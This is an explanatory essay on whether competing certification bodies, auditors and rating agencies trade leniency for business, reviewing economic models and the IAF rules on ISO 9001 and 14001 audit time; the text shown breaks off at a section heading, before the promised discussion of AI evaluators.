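# Do competing certification bodies trade leniency for market share? The evidence, and what it predicts for accredited AI evaluators

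## What is a certification market, and what would count as trading leniency for business?

In a certification market, independent bodies check organisations against a published standard and issue certificates to those that meet it. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, defines certification as an independent body's written assurance that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. Two of the best-known certificates are for ISO 9001, which covers quality management, and ISO 14001, which covers environmental management. Factory audits, vehicle inspections, financial audits and credit ratings work in broadly similar ways. Laws of 2026 have begun to create a comparable market for organisations that test the most capable AI models.

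In many certification markets, the organisation being examined chooses and pays its examiner. This raises the worry that examiners who are lenient with clients will take business from those who are not. Testing this requires knowing who does what in the market and having a fairly strict definition of leniency.

### Who chooses, who pays and who relies on the result

Suppose a workshop of forty people makes fittings for pumps. Its largest customer, a pump manufacturer, tells its suppliers that it will soon buy only from firms with an ISO 9001 certificate. Such pressure is common. ISO recommends the standard to small firms, saying that customers and supply chains want confidence in them as they grow. Accredia, Italy's accreditation body, lists supplier selection and the right to tender for contracts among the uses of certificates.

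ISO 9001 requires a firm to run a quality management system, meaning a set of routines for consistently supplying what customers and the law demand and for improving those routines over time, as ISO's *Quality management systems* (2026) sets out. ISO 14001 requires a comparable system for the firm's environmental responsibilities, which IAF and ISO's *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 14001* ties to preventing pollution and meeting legal obligations. Both certificates attest to the management system and not to any product. The workshop could hold a perfectly valid certificate and still ship a box of cracked fittings: IAF (2010) cautioned that certification does not necessarily ensure that every product will conform. (The IAF, or International Accreditation Forum, was the worldwide association of accreditation bodies.)

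Besides the workshop and its customer, the market has three other parties:

- The standard-setter is ISO. It writes the standard and takes no part in the audit. ISO does not certify anyone, and ISO's *How to verify an accredited certification* adds that it does not accredit certifiers either.
- The certifier, or certification body, audits the workshop and issues the certificate. The workshop chooses it, and ISO advises firms to evaluate several before settling on one. The workshop also pays: in Bureau Veritas' *The certification journey*, a large certifier's guide for clients, the invoice goes to the audited firm.
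- The accreditation body assesses the certifier and formally recognises it as competent and impartial. Usually this is the national body of the country where the certifier issues the certificate, but ISO's *How to become a certification body* leaves it to the certifier to decide whether to seek accreditation at all.

The pump manufacturer, as the customer, relies on the certification but does not choose or pay the certifier. It also does not automatically learn what the auditor found, since certifiers such as TÜV NORD send the audit report to the client. It can look the certificate up in CertSearch, a database that confirms that the certificate is valid and the certifier is accredited. It could also insist on certain certifiers or ask the workshop for the report. Whether leniency is profitable depends a good deal on how often buyers take these steps.

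ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2015), known as ISO/IEC 17021-1, is the standard for certifiers themselves. Under it, a certificate is meant to demonstrate that a management system conforms to the requirements, can consistently achieve the firm's stated policy and objectives, and is effectively in use. It defines impartiality as the presence of objectivity, meaning that conflicts of interest either do not exist or have been resolved. A certifier that depends on its clients' fees cannot eliminate the conflict, so its impartiality depends on whether it resolves it.

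The IAF, which coordinated the accreditation bodies internationally, ceased operations on 1 January 2026, and a new body, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI), has taken over its role. The IAF's *Expected outcomes for accredited certification to ISO management system standards* is now on an archive site with a notice of the closure.

### The certification cycle

The workshop first writes down its routines (how it takes orders, checks incoming metal, calibrates gauges and handles complaints) and follows them for a while. It then asks certifiers for quotes. Certifiers plan and price the work in audit days, each equal to one auditor's working day, and international rules set guideline numbers of days by firm size.

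The cycle lasts three years. Accredia (2011), quoting the edition of the certifiers' rulebook then in force, described a two-stage initial audit, a lighter surveillance audit in each of the next two years, and a full recertification audit before the certificate expires in year three. Certifiers still follow that pattern. In stage one, the auditor mainly reads the documents and judges whether the workshop is ready. In stage two, the auditor visits to check whether people follow the routines, interviewing staff and sampling records.

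Suppose the auditor finds that nobody has calibrated a pressure gauge for two years. That is a nonconformity, a finding that the workshop does not meet a requirement of the standard. The auditor grades it as major if it casts doubt on whether the system can do its job, and as minor if it looks like an isolated lapse. Much depends on the grade, which is a matter of judgement.

A nonconformity rarely ends the process. The workshop proposes corrections, and the certifier decides on the certificate once it has accepted them. Bureau Veritas promises to deliver the certificate within 30 days of closing all nonconformities and no later than 120 days after the audit. So nearly any firm that persists can get a certificate, even from a strict certifier. The share of applicants who obtain ISO certificates is therefore a poor measure of strictness, and researchers can learn more from the number and grading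 of nonconformities.

Once the certificate is in force, the auditor returns every year. TÜV NORD requires at least one surveillance audit per calendar year, except in years with a recertification audit. BIS's *Surveillance*, from India's national standards bureau, describes the same schedule, with the first visit within 12 months of certification. These visits check that the workshop still meets the standard. In the third year the certifier does a recertification audit, and if the workshop passes, the cycle begins again.

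The workshop can also change certifier partway through. Under the IAF (2023) transfer rules, the new certifier can take over an existing certificate without repeating the initial audit. It reviews the last full audit report, the latest surveillance report, open nonconformities, complaints, and the client's reasons for moving. It visits the site only if this review shows a need, and the visit does not count as an audit. Before issuing its own certificate, it must verify that the client has corrected every outstanding major nonconformity, and it must have approved the client's plans for correcting the minor ones. The old certifier has to hand over its records on request, and may not suspend a client in good standing for announcing that it will leave.

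These rules stop a workshop from moving to another certifier with a major finding still open and collecting a clean certificate. But the new certifier, which has just won the workshop's business, judges whether the old problem has really been fixed. If the workshop withholds its old reports, the only consequence is that the new certifier must treat it as a new client and carry out a fresh initial audit, possibly with people who never see the earlier findings. The IAF let certifiers set stricter procedures, but only if these did not unduly constrain a client's freedom to choose a certifier.

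### What counts as leniency

Leniency is a more favourable verdict, or a shallower examination, than the standard and the facts warrant. Leniency competition occurs when assessors win or keep clients by being more lenient than their rivals. Several ordinary features of a certification market can look like leniency to outsiders.

One is honest error. An auditor who overlooks the uncalibrated gauge because it is late in the day also gives the workshop a better verdict than it deserves. That verdict looks the same as a lenient one, and only the pattern across many audits can distinguish them. Leniency in pursuit of business should be more common when the client is valuable or likely to leave, while the rate of honest error should not rise with either. Leniency also does not require a conscious decision by the auditor. A certifier can produce it by sending inexperienced people, or by never asking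 why one auditor finds so few problems.

Differences of interpretation are close to honest error. *Certification bodies’ interpretation and application of the ISO 19011 audit process guidelines* (Sepeng, Lourens and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with managers at three accredited South African certifiers, who read ISO's auditing guidelines differently and so drew up different documents for their auditors. The sample is tiny (seven of the ten certifiers identified declined or could not take part), but the finding is easy to believe, since ISO wrote the guidelines as advice and the standards themselves are deliberately general. The same workshop could get a different audit from each of the three without any of them favouring its clients. Similarly, according to *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015*, published by ANSI, the American standards institute, results could vary greatly with who does the audit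 if there were no common rules for auditors' competence.

Honest differences between certifiers can become a problem when clients can choose among them. Opinion shopping means choosing or changing assessors to get a better verdict. Suppose every certifier is honest but has a one-in-five chance of missing a particular fault. A firm that can try three certifiers, whose errors are independent, has about a 49% chance that at least one will miss it. If one does, the firm's customers can end up with a worthless assurance even though no certifier was lenient.

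Low prices are also distinct from leniency, and are a warning sign only when the certifier achieves them by checking less. A certifier may charge less because its auditor lives near the workshop, or because it reads the records remotely and saves a hotel bill. If the auditor looks at the same evidence with the same care, the lower price reflects efficiency, and clients who switch to that certifier are behaving as customers should in a healthy market.

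A certifier may also record few nonconformities because its clients are better than average. One that specialises in well-run aerospace suppliers, for example, would look lenient compared with a certifier that accepts any client.

Leniency can take the form of a false pass or a shallow audit. In a false pass, the auditor sees the problem but reports no finding, or reports a minor one where the facts call for a major. In a shallow audit, the auditor may truthfully report everything he saw, but he has checked too little. If one in ten of the workshop's many inspection records is missing a measurement, an auditor who samples 20 records has about a 12% chance of finding nothing wrong, and one who samples 5 has about a 59% chance. The second auditor has not lied and could defend every line of the report, so a shallow audit is the safer way for a certifier to be lenient. Re-examining the same evidence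 might expose a false pass, but a shallow audit would show up, if at all, in the audit hours and sample sizes.

### Why leniency is hard to prove

All of this would be manageable if researchers knew how compliant the audited firms really were. Usually they do not; that is the reason for having auditors. A simple piece of bookkeeping shows the difficulty. Let *c* be the share of firms that truly comply, *a* the chance that an assessor wrongly fails a compliant firm, and *b* the chance that it wrongly passes one that does not comply. Then

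pass rate = *c*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *c*)*b*

Researchers often observe only the pass rate. A pass rate of 90% fits a market where 90% of firms comply and assessors make no mistakes, but it fits equally well a market where 80% comply and assessors also pass half of the rest. More data of the same kind does not help, because both markets produce the same records.

Comparing assessors is difficult because firms choose their own. Good firms may prefer a strict certifier whose name impresses customers, and weak firms may look for a lenient one, or neither may care. Firms also tidy up before an audit they know is coming, so an honest auditor may see a better workshop than the one customers deal with in other months.

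The charge that assessors trade leniency for business therefore breaks down into three claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

1. Leniency exists: assessors give better verdicts, or look less hard, than the standard and the facts warrant.
2. Leniency wins or keeps clients: firms move towards lenient assessors, or stay with them, because of it.
3. Competition increases leniency: assessors are more lenient where they have more rivals, or where clients can leave more easily, than they would be otherwise.

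Each of these could be true without the next. Auditors might be lax because they are badly trained or overworked, even if clients don't reward laxity. Clients might reward it, but accreditation or concern for the certifier's reputation could keep assessors strict however many rivals they have. A firm's move from one certifier to another also doesn't establish much by itself. Sepeng and colleagues describe firms that changed certifier in search of reliability and value, which is roughly the opposite of shopping for an easy pass.

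Researchers have found several ways round the missing information, each with its own weak spot:

- Comparing markets with more and fewer competitors. If assessors pass more clients where rivals are plentiful, and the clients are otherwise alike, competition is a plausible cause. The comparison is much more convincing when rivals arrived for reasons unrelated to how compliant the local clients were.
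- Back-checks, in which an independent party repeats the measurement soon afterwards. A consistent gap between the two readings is about the most direct evidence of false reporting there is, although it does not by itself reveal the motive.
- Results bunched just inside a limit. Honest readings of a quantity such as smoke density should spread fairly smoothly across the legal maximum, so a pile of results just below it and a hole just above suggest that somebody is adjusting the numbers. The weak spot is that clients may genuinely tune their equipment to pass by a hair.
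- Following the same client under different auditors. Much of what is peculiar to the client stays fixed, so a jump in the findings when the auditor changes probably reflects the auditor, unless the client changed auditor because something else had changed first.
- Experiments, in which researchers assign at random how auditors get their work or their pay, and then compare the reports. Random assignment deals with selection better than any statistical adjustment can, but it requires someone with authority over the market, usually a regulator, to let a lottery decide.

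## Why would a certifier gain from being lenient?

A strict verdict may cost a certifier the client, and a lenient one may cost it a good deal more if someone finds out. Leniency pays when

*s* × *V* > *d* × *L*

Here *s* is how much a strict verdict raises the chance that the client leaves, *V* is the certifier's expected profit from keeping the client, *d* is the chance that someone exposes the leniency, and *L* is the certifier's loss if that happens.

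Suppose, with invented figures, that the certifier earns €2,000 a year above its costs from the workshop that makes pump fittings, and expects to keep it as a client for five more years. If a strict audit raises the chance of losing the workshop by 0.5, being lenient is worth 0.5 × €2,000 × 5 = €5,000. Suppose also that the certifier has 500 such clients, worth €5 million in all. If being caught would destroy that business, a 0.1% chance of being caught cancels the gain. If being caught only means €20,000 of corrective work, the chance has to be 25%. Much of the disagreement about whether certifiers can be trusted is about which of these two cases is closer to reality.

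Competition affects the gain from leniency mainly through *s*. A client with only one certifier available can leave only by giving up the certificate, which its customers may require. If *s* is then 0.05, leniency is worth €500 instead of €5,000. But more rivals don't always mean a larger *s*. If the workshop's customers care who signed the certificate, a certifier's reputation for leniency gives the workshop a reason to leave, and *s* could even be negative.

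The calculation also changes when a certifier is lenient with many clients. Suppose all 500 clients are like the workshop, and each lenient certificate carries a 0.1% chance of exposure. A certifier that is strict with everyone expects to keep half its business, worth €2.5 million. One that is lenient with everyone has about a 61% chance of escaping exposure and keeping the whole €5 million, which is worth about €3 million on average. A risk just large enough to deter one lenient certificate therefore does not deter 500, because the certifier can lose its reputation only once.

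A certifier also gains from a shallow audit because it saves work, whether or not a stricter audit would have driven the client away. Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, describes a case from January 2002, when the German government had to recall the meat of 26,000 cattle because a laboratory had carried out 40,000 unreliable tests for BSE (mad cow disease). Observers mainly blamed the laboratory's wish to cut costs, although the producers knew the testing was sloppy.

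### What a client is worth

A quasi-rent is the profit an assessor expects from keeping an existing client and loses if the client leaves. The argument about its effects comes from financial auditing, where accountants check a company's accounts for its shareholders. *Auditor independence, 'low balling', and disclosure regulation* (DeAngelo, 1981) uses quasi-rents to explain why auditors often sell a first audit below cost.

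Her reasoning starts from the incumbent auditor's advantage. The incumbent already knows the client's books, while a new auditor would have to learn them and the client would have to explain itself again. The incumbent can therefore charge somewhat more than its own costs without losing the client. Rival auditors expect this profit and compete for it before the first contract. Suppose a first audit costs €8,000 to perform, and the winner can expect €2,000 above cost in each of the next two years. Bidders will be willing to lose up to €4,000 on the first audit, so its price may fall to €4,000, a practice called low-balling.

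DeAngelo argues that future profits threaten an auditor's independence, and that low-balling is a symptom of competition for those profits. Critics of low-balling thought an auditor who had sunk money into a client would have to please the client to get it back. But by the second year the €4,000 is gone, whatever the auditor reports. Only the €4,000 of future profit still depends on the report, and it would be just as large if the client had paid the full €8,000 at the start. Banning the discount would therefore leave the auditor with more money and the same reason to please the client.

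This argument seems right if auditors ignore sunk costs, but a partner who has to justify last year's loss to his colleagues may not ignore them. It also covers only an auditor's willingness to report a problem, and a low fee might well reduce the hours spent looking for one. Researchers have since tested both ideas on the fees and reports of financial auditors.

The quasi-rent is probably smaller in ISO certification. Under the IAF's transfer rules, a new certifier can take over a certificate without repeating the initial audit, so the incumbent's cost advantage shrinks. This lowers *V*, but it also makes it easier for clients to leave, which raises *s*. We can't tell from the theory which effect is larger.

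Quasi-rents can also keep an assessor honest. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, argued that a large auditor has more to lose, because being lenient with one client puts the profits from all its others at stake. In the workshop example, a certifier with 10 clients has a business worth €100,000, and deterring it takes a 5% chance of exposure. With 500 clients, a 0.1% chance is enough. Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, builds a general theory on the same idea and treats fee income spread over many clients as the key private safeguard.

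I would not want to lean on size alone, though the arithmetic is appealing.

The safeguard works only if the other clients leave after the certifier's leniency is exposed. Firms that chose the certifier for its leniency have no reason of their own to leave, but they will if their customers stop accepting its certificates. Even in a large certifier, a branch manager with a sales target may depend on three or four clients.

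### When reputation keeps a certifier honest

Strausz works out how much future business a certifier needs in order to resist a bribe. In his model, a producer arrives each period with a product whose quality is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. Buyers would pay a price equal to the quality if they knew it, but they learn it only after buying. An honest certifier charges a fee *p* to measure the quality and publish the result.

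Products without a certificate sell for their average quality, so certification is worth a fee of *p* only to producers whose quality is at least 2*p*. At a fee of 0.25, the better half of producers certify. If measuring costs nothing, the certifier earns 0.125 per period on average, the most it can earn honestly.

The certifier could instead offer a producer the top grade in return for a side payment. A producer with a poor product would pay up to 0.75, because the product sells for 1 with the top grade and 0.25 otherwise. Buyers then discover the truth and never believe the certifier again. The certifier therefore stays honest only if its future business is worth at least 0.75 to it today, or six times its honest profit per period.

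If two certifiers charge the same fee and share the producers equally, each earns half as much from honesty, but the bribe is as large as before. Future profits must still be worth 0.75 to each certifier, which now takes twelve periods' profit instead of six. Honesty is therefore easiest to sustain when one certifier has all the business, and Strausz concludes that price competition tends to leave only one, charging the lowest fee at which buyers can still trust it. He also finds that honesty may require a higher fee than a monopolist would choose. The effect is tiny in this example, where a fee of 0.29 lowers the requirement from 6 periods' profit to about 5.8.

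How fees affect a certifier's honesty depends on what it gains from leniency. If the gain is the client's own future fees, as in the workshop example, a general fall in margins changes little, because the gain and the business at risk shrink together. Strausz's side payment and the money a certifier saves by skipping audit days do not shrink with the fee. Suppose a shallow audit saves €1,500 a year, or €7,500 over five years. If the certifier's business is worth €5 million, a 0.15% chance of exposure is enough to deter it. If price competition cuts the yearly margin from €2,000 to €500, the business is worth only €1.25 million and the chance has to be 0.6%. By this reasoning, price competition should lead to shallow audits more readily than to false passes.

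Strausz argues that the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, the 2002 American law that separated auditing from consulting after the energy company Enron collapsed, may make auditors easier to capture because losing consulting income leaves them with less to lose. But consulting work can also serve as a bribe. Strausz notes that Enron's auditor, Andersen, allegedly received lucrative extra contracts in exchange for favourable reports. The Act therefore removes both a deterrent and a temptation, and his model alone cannot show which matters more.

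This argument assumes that buyers detect every false certificate after one purchase and then stop trusting the certifier. That is a strong assumption for management-system certificates, even though Strausz lists ISO certifiers among his examples. The workshop could neglect its gauges for years and still ship sound fittings, and a cracked batch would prove little, since a valid certificate doesn't guarantee that every product is good. Where detection is slow, a certifier can take money for false certificates from many clients before anyone notices. Strausz acknowledges that imperfect detection calls for a more complicated theory.

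### Who believes the certificate

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2012) drops the assumption that all buyers are alert. It models credit rating agencies, which grade how likely a bond is to default and usually charge the bond's issuer. In the model, some investors understand this conflict of interest, while others take every rating at face value.

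A rating agency gets an imperfect reading of whether an investment is good or bad and proposes a rating. The issuer pays only if it wants the rating published, so a bad rating earns the agency nothing. If the investment later defaults, investors find out whether the agency lied, and a liar loses its future profits. The agency therefore inflates the rating when its fee exceeds the expected loss of those profits. Suppose its readings are right 90% of the time, a bad investment defaults 20% of the time, and future profits are worth €10 million. An inflated rating then has an 18% chance of ending in default, so the agency will lie for any fee above €1.8 million. In a boom, when bad investments default only 2% of the time, any fee above €180,000 is enough. Trusting investors strengthen the incentive to inflate because they overpay for inflated issues, which lets issuers pay higher fees.

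The model has become a standard reference for the claim that competition harms ratings. In the model, the harm arises because the issuer gets two chances at a good rating and can hide the worse one. A second agency does not in itself make lying more attractive. A monopolist gains more from inflating a rating, since a second good rating adds less than the first, but it also has more to lose. When Bolton and colleagues let future profits arise within a two-period version of the model, the condition for lying is the same with one agency as with two. They also find that two truthful agencies serve the market better than one that lies.

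The model requires a fee that depends on the verdict, but certifiers usually charge by the audit day, whatever they decide. Their future income can still depend on the verdict, because a disappointed client can go elsewhere at renewal.

Competition has the opposite effect in Lizzeri (1999), *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, which models a certifier that never lies but chooses how much to reveal. Lizzeri shows that a single certifier will reveal only whether quality meets a minimal standard. If it certifies Strausz's products and declares only that each one reaches the lowest possible quality, every product passes. Buyers assume the worst of any product without a certificate, so every producer will pay up to 0.5, the average quality, for one. The certifier tells buyers nothing and earns 0.5 per product, four times what it could earn by publishing exact results.

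Several things have to hold for this: the certifier is alone, binds itself in advance to a rule for what it will publish, and takes no bribes. With rivals, Lizzeri finds, competition can lead to full revelation, because a more informative certificate attracts the better producers. That mechanism needs buyers who can tell one certificate from another, which is exactly what trusting investors fail to do. The difference over competition between his model and that of Bolton and colleagues is thus largely a difference over buyers. (A certifier with an undemanding pass mark is not lenient in the strict sense, since it applies its own standard correctly. ISO certifiers do not write their standard, but they have some of the same freedom in how they grade nonconformities.)

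Later models give results between these. In *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001), the producer chooses the quality, and a certifier raises it, though not to the level it would reach if buyers were fully informed. In *Competition in Certification Markets* (Fazeli, 2019, unpublished), competing certifiers choose different standards, with the leader setting a high one and the follower the minimum. In *Race to the Top* (2015), Wang and Xu find that competition worsens rating inflation when issuers pay for publication, but reduces it when agencies may publish unsolicited ratings, because issuers can then no longer suppress unfavorable ones.

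Stahl and Strausz (2017) show in *Certification and Market Transparency* that markets can be more transparent when sellers pay for certification than when buyers do. Sellers use certificates to signal quality, so buyers can also infer something about quality when a seller chooses not to buy one. This can give buyers more information, but it doesn't protect them from a certifier that sells false verdicts.

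### Shopping among honest assessors

Opinion shopping works even when every evaluator is honest, and it works better the more often they err. If each evaluator wrongly passes a bad case 30% of the time, a client with a bad case who can pick the best of three independent verdicts gets a pass with probability 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

Buyers lose information even if they know that applicants shop around. Suppose half of all applicants are good and always pass, while each evaluator independently passes 30% of the rest. With a single evaluator, 77% of those who pass are good. If applicants can try three evaluators and use the best result, only 60% are. Buyers who know about the shopping will trust the certificate less, but others will still assume the figure is 77%.

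If all three evaluators use the same method and miss the same things, the client gains nothing by trying all three. If half of each evaluator's misses come from a shared blind spot and the rest are independent, the chance that at least one passes the client is about 53%. Common methods therefore limit shopping but leave the shared blind spot in place.

Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) use this mechanism in a model to explain why credit ratings became inflated when they did. Issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s without an obvious upward bias, so the conflict of interest alone could not account for the timing. They argue that assets became more complex. Each agency in the model gives an unbiased forecast, but forecasts of complex assets differ more, and the issuer publishes the best one. If three forecasts follow a bell curve around the truth, the highest overshoots by about 0.85 standard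 deviations (a measure of scatter) on average. Doubling the scatter doubles the bias, even if the agencies are as honest as before.

How far this applies to ISO certificates depends on the cost of trying a second certifier. The workshop would have to pay for another initial audit, and it can usually get its certificate from the first certifier by correcting what the auditor found. It would switch mainly when the corrections cost more than the extra audit.

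### When to expect leniency competition

Taken together, the models imply that leniency competition should be strongest under the following conditions, each of which evidence from real markets can test:

1. Clients choose their assessor and can leave cheaply. Leniency should then rise with the number of rivals within reach, and fall if somebody else assigns the assessor.
2. Those who rely on the verdict treat all assessors alike. If they prefer assessors with a name for strictness, competition may raise standards.
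3. A single client provides a large share of the income of whoever decides the verdict, whether that is a firm, a branch or one auditor.
4. Exposure is rare, slow or cheap. Leniency should shrink when back-checks begin or penalties rise.
5. Price competition has thinned the profit on careful work, in which case the effect should appear mainly as shorter audits.
6. Assessors often disagree about the same case, and clients can keep unfavourable results private. Shopping should then produce undeserved passes even where no assessor is biased.

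## Have ISO 9001 and ISO 14001 certifiers competed by cutting prices and audit time?

All ISO certifiers audit against the same standards, so they compete in large part on price. A certifier can lower its price by cutting its day rate, which reduces what it earns for the same audit, or by booking fewer audit days, which preserves its margin on each remaining day but gives the auditor less time to examine the client. International rules limit how far an accredited certifier can cut audit days, but they allow larger cuts than the headline limit suggests.

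### How certifiers set audit time

The rules are in IAF's *Determination of Audit Time of Quality, Environmental, and Occupational Health & Safety* (2023), usually called MD 5. They bind every certifier that holds accreditation from an IAF member. Global ACI has since reissued MD 5 under its own reference number, and UKAS (2026), the British accreditation body, told certifiers in August that the text had not changed in substance. The calculation has three steps:

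1. The certifier counts the "effective" personnel, meaning everyone whose work the certificate covers, on all shifts and including contractors. It converts part-timers to full-time equivalents, and may count fewer people where many do repetitive work such as cleaning, driving or answering calls.
2. It looks up that number in a table of average times for an initial audit.
3. It adjusts the result for the client's circumstances and rounds to the nearest half day.

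For ISO 14001 the table also depends on how complex the client's environmental impacts are. Some of the rows, in audit days, are:

| Effective personnel | ISO 9001 | ISO 14001, low complexity | ISO 14001, medium | ISO 14001, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–10 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 26–45 | 4 | 4 | 5.5 | 7 |
| 86–125 | 7 | 5.5 | 8 | 11 |
| 176–275 | 9 | 7 | 10 | 13 |
| 626–875 | 12 | 10 | 13 | 17 |

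An audit day is normally eight hours, and certifiers may not plan longer days to book fewer of them. Typically at least 80% of the time should go to the audit itself, and the rest to planning and writing the report. Surveillance each year takes about a third of the time spent on the initial audit, and recertification takes about two thirds of the time a new initial audit would need.

Certifiers can adjust the table time up or down. Interpreters, scattered buildings, heavy regulation and high-risk products require more time. A certifier may book less time if, for example, the client does not design its own products, has a compact site, is highly automated or runs a mature management system. It may also book less if it already certifies the client to another standard, or if the client holds a certificate from another scheme. The certifier must record its reasons, give them to the client and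 make them available to its accreditation body. The total reduction may not exceed 30% of the table time.

Some of these reasons are factual, such as whether the firm has a design department. Others, such as the maturity of the system, are judgements that the certifier makes while trying to win the contract.

### What the largest reduction does to a price

Fabricated metal products are normally a medium-risk business under MD 5, so the audit time for the forty-person workshop that makes pump fittings would start from the table's 4 days. The largest permitted reduction brings this to 2.8 days, which rounds to 3. MD 5 does not cover prices, but if the certifier charges €1,000 a day, the reduction cuts the cost of the initial audit from €4,000 to €3,000.

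The workshop also saves on the two surveillance audits in later years. At the audit time given in the table, each takes a day and a half, so the workshop buys 7 days in total before recertification and pays €7,000. With the full reduction, it buys 5 days and pays €5,000.

The certifier can also cut audit time by counting fewer employees. Suppose 30 of the 40 people run machines, and the certifier counts them as 15 because their work is repetitive. The effective number falls to 25, and the table time falls to 3 days. The certifier can then take 30% off that, which leaves 2.1 days, rounded to 2. The initial audit now costs half as much as it did at the start, and the auditor may have about 13 hours on site instead of 26.

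If halving the audit time also halves the number of records an auditor samples, from 20 to 10, the chance of missing a fault present in one record in ten rises from about 12% to 35%.

Certifiers do use the headcount this way. In *Audit time determination* (2019), European Accreditation, the association of European accreditation bodies, answered a question about a client with 240 staff. The certifier had based the audit time on 98 effective personnel, giving as its reason that 140 factory workers did repetitive jobs. (Excluding all 140 would still leave 100.) The association replied that MD 5 sets no specific limit on this step and only requires the certifier to have its justification available, and that the 30% cap applies afterwards. The table gives 9 days for 240 people and 7 for 98, and the full 30% reduction would cut the 7 days to 5. The client would then get 44% less audit time than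 the table gives for its actual headcount, and the certifier would still be within the cap.

For ISO 14001, the certifier also chooses the client's complexity category. Ordinary metal fabrication counts as low complexity and the chemical treatment of metal surfaces as medium. If the workshop also plates some of its fittings, a certifier that rates the workshop as medium starts from 5.5 days, while one that considers the plating trivial rates it as low, starts from 4 days and can go down to 3. MD 5 requires certifiers to document their reasons whenever they put a client in a lower category than is usual for its sector.

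These adjustments need not be lenient. Thirty people doing the same job probably take less time to audit than thirty people doing different ones, and a rule that ignored this would waste clients' money. But an honest adjustment and a sales discount use the same calculation and can produce the same audit time. Accreditation bodies can check the overall pattern by asking a certifier to show that its average audit time for specified clients is close to the table's figures. A certifier that gave everyone the maximum reduction would fail this check unless it specialised in simple, low-risk firms. A later section covers whether accreditors actually ask for this.

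The customer who relies on the certificate has less information, since MD 5 does not require anyone to show him the audit-time calculation. Two certifiers might each quote the workshop €3,000, one for 4 days at €750 and the other for 3 days at €1,000. The pump manufacturer would see the same certificate in either case.

### What is known about price competition

The best-known complaints about cheap certification come from the IAF's March 2007 meeting in San Francisco, which Laura Smith covered for the trade magazine *Quality Digest*. Participants from several parts of the world warned that widespread cut-rate certification could undermine the credibility of all certificates. Nigel Croft, who led the ISO committee responsible for ISO 9001, divided certifiers into "good guys" and "bad guys" and said the bad guys cared only about market share. Smith reports that North America had about 10 certifiers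 in the late 1990s and almost 100 a decade later, and that more than 750 were operating worldwide. As competition grew, she writes, more auditors and certifiers became willing to negotiate their day rates.

This is good evidence that people in the industry saw strong price pressure, but much weaker evidence that audits by accredited certifiers got worse. Smith describes the cut-rate certifiers as few and usually unaccredited, so MD 5 would not have applied to most of them. She also treats the day rate as the only negotiable part of a quote, which would mean that clients bargained over margins and not the length of the audit, though MD 5 now plainly allows some bargaining over the days too. Several of the people she quotes had a commercial interest in the subject, including a marketing director at DNV, a large accredited certifier that competes with the cheap ones. A tenfold rise in certifiers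 is also weak evidence of more competition for each client without knowing how many more firms wanted certificates.

In *ISO 9001 Management System*, Croft describes a later project he took part in, a study of ISO 9001 in twelve developing Asian economies by UNIDO, the UN's industrial development organisation. The project also developed a method for visiting certified firms to judge how much confidence their certificates deserved, which the IAF adopted as guidance for its members. According to The Auditor, a trade publication, firms' performance and the confidence they inspired differed notably by certifier and by accreditation body.

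Some certifiers may have been lenient, but others may have had better clients or auditors, and the finding does not show that the weaker certifiers were cheaper. The results were favourable overall, with more than 95% of the certified firms surveyed calling certification a good or very good investment and purchasers mostly satisfied with their certified suppliers. IAF's *Study into the value of ISO 9001* (2017) likewise presented the results as positive for firms, customers and economies. The IAF had a stake in that conclusion because it was a partner in the study and coordinated the system being studied.

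Accreditation bodies have disagreed about how firmly to fix audit time. A draft of IAF's *Determination of Audit Time of Quality and Environmental Management Systems* (2015) on Accredia's website carries unsigned notes in Italian. According to one, UKAS wanted to drop the tables of audit days and rely on a general principle. According to another, Accredia could ask certifiers for the average of the discounts they give on audit time, which should be close to the table. The notes are informal, and UKAS may have described its position differently.

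Headcount is a crude guide to how much there is to audit, so a table based on it can push certifiers into selling simple clients more audit days than they need. Without a table, though, a certifier could undercut its rivals just by arguing that a shorter audit was long enough. The tables survived, but when the new edition took effect in June 2016, UKAS's *IAF MD5*, a bulletin for certifiers, reported inconsistencies in how certifiers applied it, so the same firm could still have received different quotes.

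The rule may change again. At its 2025 General Assembly, IAF (2025) recommended that Global ACI take over the unfinished revision of MD 5, along with new guidance on remote audits. This work could reopen debate over how much freedom certifiers should have to set audit time, and remote methods now make it easier to argue that fewer days are enough.

### Have audits become shorter?

Comparing audit times over the years for firms of the same size and kind would be the obvious test, but none of the surveys or official documents discussed here does this. The claim that competition has shortened audits therefore rests largely on what practitioners say, and they disagree about what a shorter audit means.

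Some of the necessary data exist. Under IAF's *Collection of Data to Provide Indicators of Management System Certification Bodies' Performance* (2023), in application since 2016, accreditation bodies must collect five figures from each certifier every year, separately for each country and standard:

- the number of valid certificates
- the number of auditors
- the number of transfers accepted from other certifiers
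- the number of overdue audits
- the number of auditor-days delivered

The figures are meant to help accreditation bodies plan their checks. UKAS collects such data through a yearly questionnaire, sent about seven months before it assesses the certifier's head office, according to its *Implementation of IAF MD15:2014*. The IAF did not require anyone to publish the results.

Dividing a certifier's auditor-days by its certificates would give a rough measure of audit length. After its first cycle, a firm like the workshop needs about 1.8 days a year at table time and about 1.3 with the full reduction. If a certifier's figure drifted down from about 1.8 to about 1.3 while its clients stayed the same, there would be fair reason for suspicion.

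A certifier's clients change over time, and it does not have to report how large they are. A certifier that takes on many small firms will deliver fewer audit days per certificate without shortening any audit. The figure will also fall if more clients have their quality and environmental systems audited together, because a joint audit can take less time than two separate ones while the IAF's rules count a certificate for each standard. Certifiers may also count differently. In European Accreditation's *Annual Indicators* (2017), one national accreditor complained that certifiers had sent it no useful information on overdue audits and had not defined when an audit was overdue.

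Audits could also become shorter for legitimate reasons. MD 5 allows less time for mature systems and automated plants, so average times should fall somewhat as firms renew their certificates and replace people with machines. Remote auditing need not reduce audit days, because time an auditor spends on video calls or checking records electronically may count towards the audit, and travel never did. Kafel and Rogala (2022), cited by Sepeng and colleagues, found no statistically significant difference between on-site and remote auditing. This is mildly reassuring, although Sepeng and colleagues point out that remote audits may have the same inconsistencies as on-site ones.

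### What firms say they want from a certifier

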